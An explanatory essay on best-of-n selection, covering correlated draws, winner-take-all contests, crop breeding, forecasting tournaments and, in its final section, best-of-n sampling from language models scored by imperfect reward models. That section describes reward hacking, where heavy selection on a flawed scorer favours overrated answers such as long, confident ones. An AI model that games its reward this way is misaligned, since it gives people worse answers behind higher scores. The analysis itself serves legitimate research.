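The expected number of passers is the number of draws multiplied by the tail probability of one draw. Expected values add whether or not the draws are independent, so correlation doesn't change this number. It does change how the passers are distributed over sets of 100 draws. At a correlation of 0.5, fewer than half as many sets contain a passer as when the draws are independent, but those that do contain more than twice as many on average. At a correlation of 1, all 100 draws in a set are identical, so they pass or fail together.

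The relevant column depends on what the selector needs. A publisher who earns the same from every bestseller can ignore correlation when estimating average income. A research team that needs one working compound should look at the chance of getting at least one. An insurer should worry about clusters, because 13 large claims at once may bankrupt a company that could have paid them one at a time.

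### Why a varied pool can beat a better one

Suppose a selector can choose the best of 100 candidates from either of two pools, each with an SD of 10. Candidates in the first pool average 103, but their scores have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all trained at the same school. Candidates in the second average 100, and their scores are independent. The expected best is 120.7 in the first pool and 125.1 in the second. The first pool's mean would have to be more than seven points above the second's to make up for the correlation. The same reasoning applies to a panel of near-identical top forecasters.

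Someone who picks a candidate at random, or uses the average of all of them, should still prefer the first pool. The second pool's advantage also depends on how well the judge, whether a person or a reward model, can recognise the best candidate. If the judge's scores contain independent noise with an SD of 40 points, four times the spread of quality, the pools are about equally good. With more noise than that, the first pool, which has the higher mean, is better.

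### Contests with few winners

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, analysed contests in which a fixed proportion of entrants win. When fewer than half win, a contestant improves her chances by making her performance more variable and less correlated with her rivals'. The reverse is true when more than half win.

In a large field of equally good, independent contestants with an SD of 1, if the top tenth win, a winning score is at least about 1.28 above the mean. A contestant who raises her own SD to 1.5 without changing her mean doubles her chance of winning, from 10% to 20%. If the top nine tenths win instead, the same change lowers her chance from 90% to 80%.

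Performing independently of rivals can help a contestant as much as taking more risk. Suppose the rivals' performances have a correlation of 0.5, as those of fund managers might if they held similar shares. A contestant whose performance is equally correlated with theirs has a 10% chance of reaching the top tenth. If she has the same mean and SD but is independent of them, her chance is 23%, because she sometimes does well when they all do badly. In a contest that nine tenths of entrants win, independence would reduce her chance from 90% to 77%.

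If every contestant raises the SD to 1.5, these gains disappear and each again has a 10% chance of winning. But a contestant who alone kept an SD of 1 would have only a 2.7% chance. Gaba and colleagues show that when few contestants win, choosing the riskier performance is the best response whatever the others do.

The organiser loses from this race if the added risk is pure luck. If ability accounted for half of the original variance, the winners' ability would average 0.88 above the field's before the race and 0.59 after it, although their scores would be much higher.

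Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, conclude that contestants should maximise variability when they are in a weak position and minimise it when they are in a strong one. For example, someone whose mean is 2 in the original field has a 76% chance of reaching the top tenth, and raising her SD to 1.5 would reduce that chance to 68%.

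### Breeding for the best line

Plant breeders sometimes seek variance. To develop a new variety of a self-fertilising crop such as barley, a breeder crosses two parents, grows many lines (strains that breed true) from the offspring, and sells the best. Schnell and Utz (1975), in *F1-Leistung und Elternwahl in der Züchtung von Selbstbefruchtern*, a German conference paper on choosing parents, argued that the breeder should judge a cross by the line she can expect to select from it rather than by the average of all its lines.

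They called this quantity the cross's usefulness, and it rises with the number of lines tested, their genetic variance and the heritability, which is the reliability of the field trials as a measure of genetic value. In the form that breeders now use,

U = μ + i·h·σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and SD of the lines' genetic values, i is the selection intensity and h is the square root of the heritability. If the breeder keeps one line out of n, i is c(n), and with perfect trials h is 1. The formula is then the one for the expected best of n.

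In the barley crosses of *Prediction of Means and Variances of Crosses With Genome-Wide Marker Effects*, average yields ranged from 82.85 to 97.31 decitonnes per hectare, and genetic variances from 0.96 to 15.20, which correspond to SDs of about 1.0 and 3.9. With perfect trials and 100 lines per cross, a cross with the largest SD could average 7.3 decitonnes less than one with the smallest and still produce an equally good best line. That is about half the range of the averages, so spread could change the ranking of crosses, but a large difference in means would still outweigh it.

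Schnell and Utz also used selection intensity to compare two ways of choosing parents. Crossing eight parents in every combination gives 28 hybrids to test. The same number of field plots could test 56 potential parents directly, which allows 1,540 pairings ranked by the parents' average. They gave selection intensities of 2.01 for the best of 28 and 3.34 for the best of 1,540. The hybrids' performance would therefore have to predict usefulness about 1.66 times as well as the parents' average to be the better guide, which they thought unlikely in practice.

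The figure of 3.34 assumes that the 1,540 averages are independent, but each parent appears in 55 of them. The highest average always belongs to the two best parents, and if parents' results are independent and normal, its expected value is about 3.0 SDs above the mean. The 28 hybrids also share parents, so correcting for shared parents changes the comparison between the two methods less than it changes the intensities.

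Later studies disagree on how much breeders gain by including variance. *Genetic gain increases by applying the usefulness criterion* (2017) reports that choosing crosses by estimated usefulness rather than by predicted mean added 0.14 genetic SDs to the gain when breeders kept the top 1% of each cross. Kinoshita, Sakurai and colleagues (2025) simulated breeding of the medicinal plant perilla in *Optimization of crossing strategy based on the usefulness criterion in interpopulation crosses* and found benefits mainly among the best individuals, where a criterion based on the tail should help.

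Wang, Feldmann and Runcie (2024), in *Why usefulness is rarely useful*, are more sceptical. They simulated crosses using genetic data from 1,007 strawberry plants. Adding predicted variance to the predicted mean helped noticeably only when few genes affected the trait, heritability was high and selection within each cross was strict, and even then the gain was small. It helps so little because crosses differ much more in their means than in their SDs. According to a formula they cite for idealised crosses, the variance of the SDs is 1/(4L) of the variance of the means, where L is the number of relevant genes. Taking square roots, the SDs vary only a sixteenth as much as the means when there are 64 genes. Multiplying the SDs by 2.67, the selection intensity for the top 1%, raises this to about a sixth.

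The variance is also harder to predict than the mean, as *The Potential of Genome-Wide Prediction to Support Parental Selection* found in a commercial barley programme. It also reports a correlation of −0.72 between the mean and variance of grain yield across families, so a breeder who seeks variance there will usually have to accept a lower mean. The criterion is also limited in livestock, because a pair of animals produces few offspring. *Improving selection decisions with mating information by accounting for Mendelian sampling variances* notes that basing selection intensity on family size, as Schnell and Utz did, makes more sense for crops with tens or hundreds of offspring per cross.

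### What to infer from the best of k tries

An observer often sees only the best of k results and has to estimate the true value behind it. If each result came from a different candidate with their own true value, the earlier shrinkage formula still applies to the winner. When the candidates are independent and the distribution of true values is known, the losers' lower scores provide no further information about the winner's true value, so an extra deduction for having come first would correct for luck twice.

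If all k tries instead measure the same thing, as when a researcher runs one experiment ten times and reports the highest result, they differ only in noise. The observer should then subtract the expected value of the largest of the k noise terms from the reported result. Suppose the noise is normal with an SD of 10 and the reported result is 75. If the observer has no other information, a reasonable estimate of the true value is 75 after one try, but 59.6 if 75 was the highest of ten.

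Once the observer has made this correction, selection can make the report more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that with normal noise, the best of k tries is better evidence than one random try, and that it gets better as k increases. A single draw from a standard normal distribution has an SD of 1, while the best of ten has an SD of 0.59 and the best of 100 has an SD of 0.43. As k increases, the observer has to deduct more from the report but knows more precisely how much to deduct.

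Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a treatment has no effect or an effect of one noise SD, and accepts a 5% chance of approving a useless treatment. If she sees one random result, she approves the treatment when that result is above 1.64, and misses 74% of effective treatments. If she knows she is seeing the best of ten results, she raises the cutoff to 2.57 and misses 55%. She does better with the best of ten than with one random result, but she would do far better with all ten, because she could use their average and miss only about 6%.

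With exponential noise, selection harms the evaluator. The best of ten exponential draws has an SD 1.24 times that of a single draw, and in the same test the share of missed treatments rises slightly, from 86.4% to 86.9%. The Gumbel distribution, for which F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)), lies between these cases. Raising F(x) to the power k gives exp(−k·exp(−x)), which equals F(x − ln k). The best of k draws therefore has the same distribution as one draw shifted up by ln k, so selection neither helps nor harms an observer who knows k. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that selection helps when the noise is a concave transformation of Gumbel noise, which gives it a thinner upper tail, and harms when the transformation is convex.

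As k grows without limit, the true value can be determined exactly from the best of k tries if the hazard rate of the noise rises without limit, as it does for normal noise. With Laplace or exponential noise, some uncertainty always remains. Even with normal noise, the uncertainty shrinks very slowly, and after a million tries the remaining SD is still about a quarter of what it is after one.

Another limit is that repetition cannot remove noise that all the tries share, such as the error of a faulty instrument. When half of the noise variance is shared, the best of 100 has an SD of 0.77 instead of 0.43. The right deduction falls from 2.51 SDs to 1.77, so an observer who assumes independence will subtract too much and underestimate the true value.

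Seeing only results that pass a fixed cutoff is different from seeing the best of k, although both favour high results. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normal noise, a stricter cutoff always makes a result less informative. Suppose a journal publishes only results above 2 noise SDs. Published results average 2.37 if there is no effect and 2.53 if the true effect is one SD, so a large difference in the true effect barely changes the published average. The best of k, by contrast, rises by the full amount of any increase in the true value.

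Candidates for certain teaching posts in France draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. If a candidate can foresee how well each would go, and performance varies normally around ability, the examiners see the better of two performances. This is on average 0.56 SDs above the candidate's ability, so the examiners should deduct that amount. The adjusted score then varies around ability with an SD only 0.83 times that of a single performance, so letting candidates choose gives the examiners better information than assigning one subject at random.

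All this requires the observer to know k. If the evaluator in the treatment example does not know she is seeing the best of ten, she keeps her cutoff at 1.64 and approves 40% of useless treatments instead of 5%. She also approves more of the effective ones, so she is not always worse off. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the gains and losses cancel exactly if the noise is symmetrical, the evaluator was undecided beforehand, and she unknowingly sees the better of two results. With very many tries she would approve almost everything, so the results would no longer help her.

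An evaluator who suspects selection but does not know its extent also loses information. With Gumbel noise, selection is harmless if k is known, but uncertainty about k does harm because a high result could come from a good treatment or from many attempts. In a 2017 presentation of *Strategic Sample Selection*, the same economists warned that some results may then be too good to be true, so that a higher result is worse news than a lower one. People may also fail to make the right correction when they could. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on this model, in which participants playing the researcher selected results much as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from it.

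## Picking forecasters by their results

A forecasting contest is a form of best-of-n selection in which many forecasters answer the same questions and the one with the best score wins. Even with fair scoring, the winner of a large contest may not be one of the best forecasters in it, though organisers and spectators tend to assume otherwise.

### Scoring a probability

In a prediction tournament, each contestant states a probability for every event on a list, such as whether a prime minister will leave office before January. Under squared-error scoring, a contestant who states a probability q gets (1 − q)² points if the event happens and q² points if it doesn't, and the lowest total wins. A forecast of 0.7 therefore adds 0.09 points if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (The Brier score, which most tournaments use, is the same measure up to a factor of two.)

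If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is due to chance, and even a forecaster who knows the true probability cannot avoid it. The term (q − p)² is the squared forecast error. The total is lowest when q equals p, so a contestant who wants the lowest expected score should report what she believes.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, but Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, point out that we can still tell from the scores who is better. All contestants answer the same questions, so the randomness of the events adds the same expected amount to each total, and this amount cancels when we subtract one total from another. Over 100 questions, the squared errors add up to 1 point for someone whose forecasts are typically off by 0.1 and 4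 points for someone whose forecasts are off by 0.2, so the first person's expected score is 3 points lower.

### A tournament that the best never win

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants. The true probabilities were 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten questions at each level. Each contestant was off by the same amount on every question, too high or too low at random. The simulation moved any forecast below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. These errors were spread evenly across contestants from 0 to 0.3, so the 100th most accurate contestant was off by about 0.1.

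The most accurate contestants never won. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, a result that Aldous says might make one suspect a mistake in the code.

In direct comparisons, the more accurate forecaster usually won. A perfect forecaster, who knows every true probability, beat a contestant with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments, and a contestant with an error of 0.1 beat one with an error of 0.2 in 92%. But to win the tournament, the perfect forecaster has to beat every other contestant. Going by Aldous's figures for pairs, about 35 of the 300 contestants can be expected to score better than the perfect forecaster.

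### Why a moderate error wins

The cause is easiest to see when every event is a fair coin toss. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 each time, gets 0.25 points whatever happens, and finishes 100 questions with exactly 25.0. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random scores 26 on average. Aldous gives this score an SD of 0.98 and the contestant about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. (An exact count gives an SD of 1, a 13.6% chance of winning outright and a 4.8% chance of a tie.)

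An error of size e changes the score on one question by e² − e if it points toward the outcome and by e² + e if it points away. On average, the error worsens the score by e², and luck moves it by e in either direction. Over 100 questions, the average penalty adds up to 100e² and the luck has an SD of 10e. For small errors, the spread therefore grows faster than the average gets worse.

| Error on every question | Average score | SD of score | Chance of beating a perfect forecaster | Expected best score among 100 such contestants |
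|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | – | 25.0 |
| 0.05 | 25.25 | 0.5 | 31% | 24.0 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 1.0 | 14% | 23.5 |
| 0.15 | 27.25 | 1.5 | 7% | 23.5 |
| 0.20 | 29 | 2.0 | 2% | 24.0 |
| 0.30 | 34 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 26.5 |

A hundred perfect forecasters all score 25.0, while the luckiest of a hundred contestants with an error of 0.1 scores about 23.5, and lower scores are better. Plant breeders face the same trade-off when they choose between a cross with a good average and one with a large spread. Aldous contrasts forecasting contests with sport, where a mistake usually loses points and rarely turns out to be lucky.

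In the main simulation, the true probabilities vary, and Aldous considered the dependence between contestants' scores too complicated for a convincing rough calculation. Subtracting the perfect forecaster's score from everyone else's removes most of the difficulty, because the luck that affects all contestants alike drops out. What remains for a contestant with error e is again an average cost of 100e², with luck that has an SD of about 8.2e. If that luck is z SDs better than average, the contestant's score relative to the perfect forecaster's is

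100e² − 8.2ez,

which is lowest when e is about 0.04z. The luckiest of 100 people is typically about 2.5 SDs better than average, which puts the most favourable error at about 0.10. That is the error of the contestant at rank 100, and the winner typically finishes about one point ahead of the perfect forecaster.

The similarity of the best forecasters' answers matters as much as the extra variance among less accurate contestants. The ten most accurate contestants have errors of 0.01 or less, so their answers and scores are almost the same. Even if one of them had luck 2.5 SDs above average, they would finish only 0.2 points ahead of a perfect forecaster. As with the highly correlated draws in the last section, ten such contestants have little more chance of an exceptional result than one.

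### Larger errors and shared errors

The effect weakens when nobody is very accurate. Aldous raised the range of errors in steps, from 0.05–0.35 to 0.15–0.45, and less accurate forecasters soon became less likely to win, as one would expect. Once the smallest error in the field is above 0.1, a larger error worsens a forecaster's score by more than luck is likely to improve it. Both the winners and the top ten finishers were still less concentrated among the most accurate forecasters than one might guess.

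The effect became stronger when Aldous drew each error from a range instead of fixing its size. He also tried a field in which half the contestants always guessed too high and the other half always guessed too low. If the errors ranged upward from zero, one of the most accurate contestants usually won when events happened about as often as their probabilities implied. When unusually many or unusually few events happened, a more biased contestant could win.

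Aldous has more serious doubts about the assumption that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and probably tend to err in the same direction on a given question, so 300 of them do not make 300 independent sets of guesses. In the extreme case, everyone errs in the same direction on each question and only the size of the error differs, so the whole field shares a single value of z. In half of all tournaments the shared errors are unlucky on balance, and the most accurate contestant wins. In the other half the best error is 0.04z as before, but a single z is usually modest, and the winner would come from beyond rank 100 in fewer than 1% of tournaments. Real fields lie between this case and full independence, so the paradox is probably weaker in practice than in the simulation.

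Evidence from real tournaments also suggests that high scorers have skill. Aldous quotes a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who put the top performers from each year of a tournament into elite teams of "superforecasters". The superforecasters kept their high accuracy for two years, over hundreds of questions, although the researchers had expected them to fall back toward the average.

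This contradicts the simulation less directly than it may seem to. The simulated winner's error of about 0.1 is well below the field's average of 0.15, so the winner is a good forecaster, though not one of the best. Relative to a perfect forecaster, the winner scores about 1 point better in the first tournament and can expect to score 1 point worse in the next, while the average contestant scores 3 points worse in both. In the model, the winner's expected lead over the average therefore shrinks from 4 points to 2.

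The superforecasters' lead apparently did not shrink like that. The selection may have picked out more skill than the model allows, or the elite teams may have made their members better. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found in experiments within the tournament that training, teamwork and tracking (grouping the best forecasters together) all raised accuracy, so a steady lead may combine lasting skill with the help the selected forecasters received. Aldous notes that if tournaments are poor at finding talent, the case for training forecasters becomes stronger. He also questions whether prizes are effective for finding the best forecasters. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had offered $200,000 to the top performers in its 2018 forecasting challenge.

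### How many questions are enough

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how slowly differences in skill come to outweigh luck. He compares a forecaster who knows every probability with one who is off by 0.1, when the true probabilities are near one half. The second forecaster falls behind by 0.01 points per question on average, while luck has an SD of 0.1 on a single question. Averaging over N questions divides the SD by √N. After 100 questions, the SD equals the average gap, and the worse forecaster still comes out ahead about 16% of the time. After 400 questions, the gap is two SDs and that chance falls to about 2%.

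After N questions, an error of size e is expected to put the worse forecaster e√N standard deviations behind, so halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart equally reliably. If the worse forecaster were off by 0.05 instead of 0.1, they would still have a 16% chance of beating the better one after 400 questions, and that chance would fall to 2% only after 1,600.

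A tournament with many contestants needs even more questions. In Aldous's tournament, the error that gives the best chance of winning shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. With 400 questions instead of 100, the most likely winner would move up from about rank 100 to somewhere between ranks 40 and 50. The best contestant would still rarely win, even though a forecaster who is off by 0.1 would hardly ever beat a perfect one.

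In practice there is no perfect forecaster to compare with, but MacKay shows that two contestants' forecasts are enough to estimate how much of the gap between their scores could be luck. If their probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average scores over N questions has an SD of at most δ/√N. For forecasts that differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, this is 0.01. MacKay therefore suggests that the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the winning margin is more than two SDs, which is 0.02 points per question in this example.

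Few tournament winners meet that standard. MacKay's department, mathematics at the University of York, runs forecasting tournaments on football championships. He won the first, which covered the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, by 0.002 points per match over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. In the two tournaments that the department scored by squared error, less than 0.01 separated first place from third. MacKay concludes that each winner was probably lucky, and that the top 15 to 20 contestants could be ranked only to within three to five places.

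### Forecasters who called the big one

The public rarely sees a forecaster's full record. People become famous for predicting one dramatic event, such as a crash, that almost nobody else expected. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success may be a sign of poor judgment, as measured by average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts.

They start from the fact that extreme outcomes are rare. A good forecaster takes this into account by shrinking striking evidence toward the mean, as described in the earlier section on noise, and so seldom predicts anything extreme. A bad forecaster overreacts to such evidence and makes many extreme predictions, a few of which come true.

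A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an outcome such as next year's inflation is normally distributed around the usual forecast, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus independent normal noise. A cautious forecaster multiplies the signal by its reliability, while an overreactor reports it unchanged. A forecaster makes a correct extreme call when both their forecast and the outcome are more than 2 SDs above the usual forecast.

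| Forecaster | SD of noise in the signal | Correct extreme calls per 1,000 forecasts | False extreme calls per 1,000 forecasts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Overreacting | 1 | 14 | 64 | 1.00 |
| Cautious, better informed | 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 0.45 |

With the same information, the overreactor makes ten times as many correct extreme calls as the cautious forecaster but is much less accurate overall. Someone who counted only the correct calls would pick the wrong person, and would notice the mistake if they also counted the false alarms.

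But the better-informed forecaster also makes more than six times as many correct extreme calls as the cautious one with the poorer signal, because it has better information. A correct extreme call is a bad sign if forecasters differ mainly in how much they overreact, but a good sign if they differ mainly in what they know. Which is true of a given group is an empirical question. Denrell and Liu's argument about extreme performance also depends on how much the performers differ in reliability.

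Denrell and Fang report that two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists all fitted their model. Keohane (2011), in the *Boston Globe* article *That guy who called the big one?*, writes that the pair used predictions by about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with better records on extreme outcomes had worse records overall. Denrell (2013) says in an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six in all, had the lowest accuracy. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

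Another economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation for 2005 when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. His forecast was the most accurate of that period, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

These results support the claim that overreaction was the main difference within this panel. But they cover only three years, and the economists were all forecasting the same economy, so a few surprises may account for most of the extreme forecasts. Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions do not signal competence at all. That is too strong as a general rule, because a panel whose members differed mainly in what they knew would produce the opposite pattern.

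Extreme forecasts may also reflect ambition instead of poor judgment. Denrell says he and Fang chose the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same newspaper's panel, and found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. An independent consultant has more to gain from attention, and a forecaster who exaggerates on purpose may privately hold sensible views. The reason a forecast is extreme makes little difference to someone who has to rely on the published forecasts.

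Judging forecasters only on the disasters that occurred makes the problem worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that this makes always predicting calamity a worthwhile strategy, and that even the most skilful forecaster may look bad. A fair test must include the years without disasters, but it can still count some errors more heavily than others. A city that fears floods may accept many false alarms to avoid one missed warning, but it should decide how many before it looks at who predicted the last flood.

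### Incentives to exaggerate

The contestants have so far reported what they believe, but a prize for first place gives them a reason to report something else. In the coin-toss tournament, someone who knows that every probability is 0.5 and reports it will score 25.0. With 300 contestants whose errors range from 0 to 0.3, she has practically no chance of winning. If she reports 0.37 or 0.63 at random, her expected score gets worse, but her chance of winning rises to about 0.8%, more than twice what it would be if all contestants were equally likely to win. As in the contests that Gaba and colleagues analysed, when few contestants win, they can improve their chances by making their results more variable and less like their rivals'.

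MacKay writes that near the end of a contest, contestants in second or third place stop giving their real estimates and gamble, for instance by declaring a win certain when they believe it has a 55% chance. The leader becomes more cautious. When MacKay was ahead in 2010, he replaced his last few forecasts with safer ones, which turned out to be almost identical to the bookmakers' probabilities that his closest rival was using. Copying a rival's forecasts helps protect a lead because both contestants then gain and lose points together.

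He recommends collecting all forecasts in advance. This prevents contestants from reacting to the standings, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate in the coin-toss example, where the contestant decides to do so before the first question. His department also switched to a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a contestant gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, anyone who declares an outcome impossible receives a score of minus infinity if it happens. Some players took that risk anyway and ended with that score, which is understandable if second place and last place are worth the same.

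Squared-error scoring rewards honesty only if the payment changes in proportion to the score. Neither a bonus for exceeding a threshold nor a single first prize meets this condition. MacKay gives the example of a weather forecaster's bonus, which should be proportional to the score.

If there can be only one prize, the organiser can make each contestant's chance of winning proportional to performance. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) presents two contests in which honest reporting is the best strategy. The first guarantees that the most accurate forecaster is more likely to win than anyone else. In the second, the best forecaster's chance of winning also approaches 1 as the number of events grows, but the contest requires that learning about one event does not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Questions about two elections in the same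 country, or two prices in the same economy, would often violate this condition.

A contest can make the best forecaster more likely to win than anyone else and still give her only a small advantage. Suppose the organiser holds a lottery in which each of 300 contestants starts with an equal chance, then raises or lowers that chance by 1% of its value for every 0.01 points by which the contestant's average score is better or worse than everyone else's. In Aldous's field, a perfect forecaster's average score is 0.03 points better than the others', so her chance would rise by only 3%, from 0.33% to 0.34%. She would have no reason to lie, but the winner would be close to a random draw. An organiser who mainly wants good forecasters, and doesn't need to pick a single winner, can avoid this trade-off by paying everyone in proportion to their scores and judging them on several hundred questions.

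## Best-of-n sampling from language models with an imperfect scorer

In best-of-n sampling, a language model (the base model) writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects the choice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. Real reward models make mistakes, and a larger n gives the system more chances to pick an answer that the reward model overrates.

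### How selection changes the probability of each output

For a given prompt, let F(s) be the share of the base model's answers that score s or less. An answer with score s wins if the model draws it and the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which happens with probability F(s)^(n−1). Any of the n draws could produce it, so selection multiplies its probability by

n·F(s)^(n−1).

This assumes continuous scores, with no ties and no answer common enough to be sampled twice. The table shows the multiplier for answers at different percentiles of the base model's scores.

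| Percentile of the answer's score | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.02 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 90th | 3.9 | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| 99th | 9.1 | 37 | 0.04 |
| 99.9th | 9.9 | 91 | 368 |
| Top score | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A median answer becomes very rare even at n = 10. An answer at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as common at n = 100 but very rare at n = 1,000, because a batch that large almost always contains a higher-scoring answer.

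Best-of-n sampling increases the probability of any output by at most a factor of n. For example, suppose the base model produces an output once in a million samples, and that output always gets the highest score. With n = 1,000, it appears in about one in 1,000 selections. Each selection uses 1,000 samples, so the output still appears about once per million samples generated.

The n-fold limit doesn't depend on the formula. An output can be selected only if the model draws it, and an output with probability p has at most an np chance of being drawn at least once in n tries. The limit therefore also applies to tied scores, to whole categories of output, and to any other rule that returns one of the n samples. If 0.01% of a model's answers contain dangerous instructions, at most 1% of best-of-100 selections do, even if the reward model scores such answers highest. There is no similar limit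 on how much selection can reduce an output's probability.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of selecting an answer that is common enough to repeat. For an answer with score s, it is F(s)ⁿ − (F(s) − p)ⁿ, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer and F(s) is the probability that a single sample scores s or lower. If a model says "yes" and "no" equally often and the reward model prefers "yes", the probability of "no" after selection is 1/2ⁿ. The probability of "yes" can at most double, whatever n is.

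### What the KL divergence measures

Researchers often describe the total effect of selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the outputs that selection returns. Write u for the winner's percentile, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Its density is n·u^(n−1), and under this density the average of ln u is −1/n. The average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) is therefore

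KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The formula gives 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It measures how much the distribution changed, but not whether the answers improved, because it does not depend on the reward model. Its value is the same for an excellent scorer and for one that assigns scores at random.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the model has a finite set of possible answers. In the yes-or-no example, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which the model gives few different answers, the bound was already loose at about n = 20. The formula is accurate when every answer is rare enough that n samples are unlikely to include the same one twice.

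The KL divergence is also a poor guide to rare outputs. A value of 5.91 alone would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million output to rise to 48%, but the n-fold limit at n = 1,000 holds it to 0.1%. An output that reaches 0.1% contributes only about 0.007 to the KL divergence, so someone watching the total would hardly notice the thousandfold increase.

Beirami and colleagues also show that an answer selected by best-of-n beats a single fresh answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same reward model. The fresh answer and the n candidates all come from the same distribution, so each has the same chance of scoring highest. They compare this with a fixed cutoff, which draws answers until one reaches a set score. If 1% of answers reach the cutoff, this takes 100 samples on average, wins 99.5% of comparisons and has a KL divergence of 4.61. Best-of-100 wins 99.0% with a KL divergence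 of 3.62. The cutoff raises scores more for the same computation, but best-of-n changes the model's outputs less.

### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means selecting so strongly on a reward model's score that true quality falls. Lambert, in slides for a course on training with human feedback, says a reward model may overrate things like long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, or repeated rare words that happen to trigger a high score.

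Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a fixed "gold standard" reward model in place of human judges, who would have had to judge huge numbers of answers. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's judgments and used it to select answers. As n increased, the selected answers' proxy score kept rising, but their gold score flattened and eventually fell. The curves followed simple formulas whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

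The reweighting formula shows what determines such a curve. Let g(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the reward model's scores. The average true quality of the selected answer is

q(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, selection concentrates on roughly the top 1/n of answers by score. More samples always help if true quality keeps rising with score, even among the highest-scoring answers. If those answers are worse than the ones just below them, increasing n eventually lowers the expected quality of the selected answer. A reward model can therefore be right about nearly all answers and still fail under heavy selection, as the assessor with rare clerical errors did.

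Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that q(n) has at most one turning point, so quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state it for any bounded measure of true quality, which seems too general. Suppose answers that score between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles are good, as are those in the top millionth, and all others are bad. The chance of selecting a good answer is about 93% at n = 30, 1% at n = 10,000 and nearly 100% at n = 10 million, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold if true quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases, which covers the usual picture of over-optimisation.

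### Correct and incorrect answers as competing groups

For problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, over-optimisation is a competition between correct and incorrect answers, whose scores have different spreads. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model each group's scores as a distribution. If each answer is correct with probability p, a large batch of n answers contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. The system succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one.

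Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of a large sample behaves, to identify three possible outcomes as n grows without limit:

- The upper tail of the correct answers dominates, and accuracy approaches 100%.
- The upper tail of the incorrect answers dominates, and accuracy approaches zero.
- The two tails stay in balance, and accuracy approaches a value in between.

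If each group's scores are normally distributed, Hill and Fox's tail-ratio result implies that the group with the larger SD dominates as n grows, or the group with the higher mean if the SDs are equal. Accuracy settles at an intermediate value only if the two distributions are identical, because the scores then contain no information and accuracy stays at p.

Accuracy improves from n = 1 to n = 2 if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For normally distributed scores, this happens when correct answers have the higher mean. If incorrect answers have the lower mean but the larger SD, accuracy rises at first and then falls toward zero as n grows. If incorrect answers have the higher mean but the smaller SD, accuracy falls at first and recovers later.

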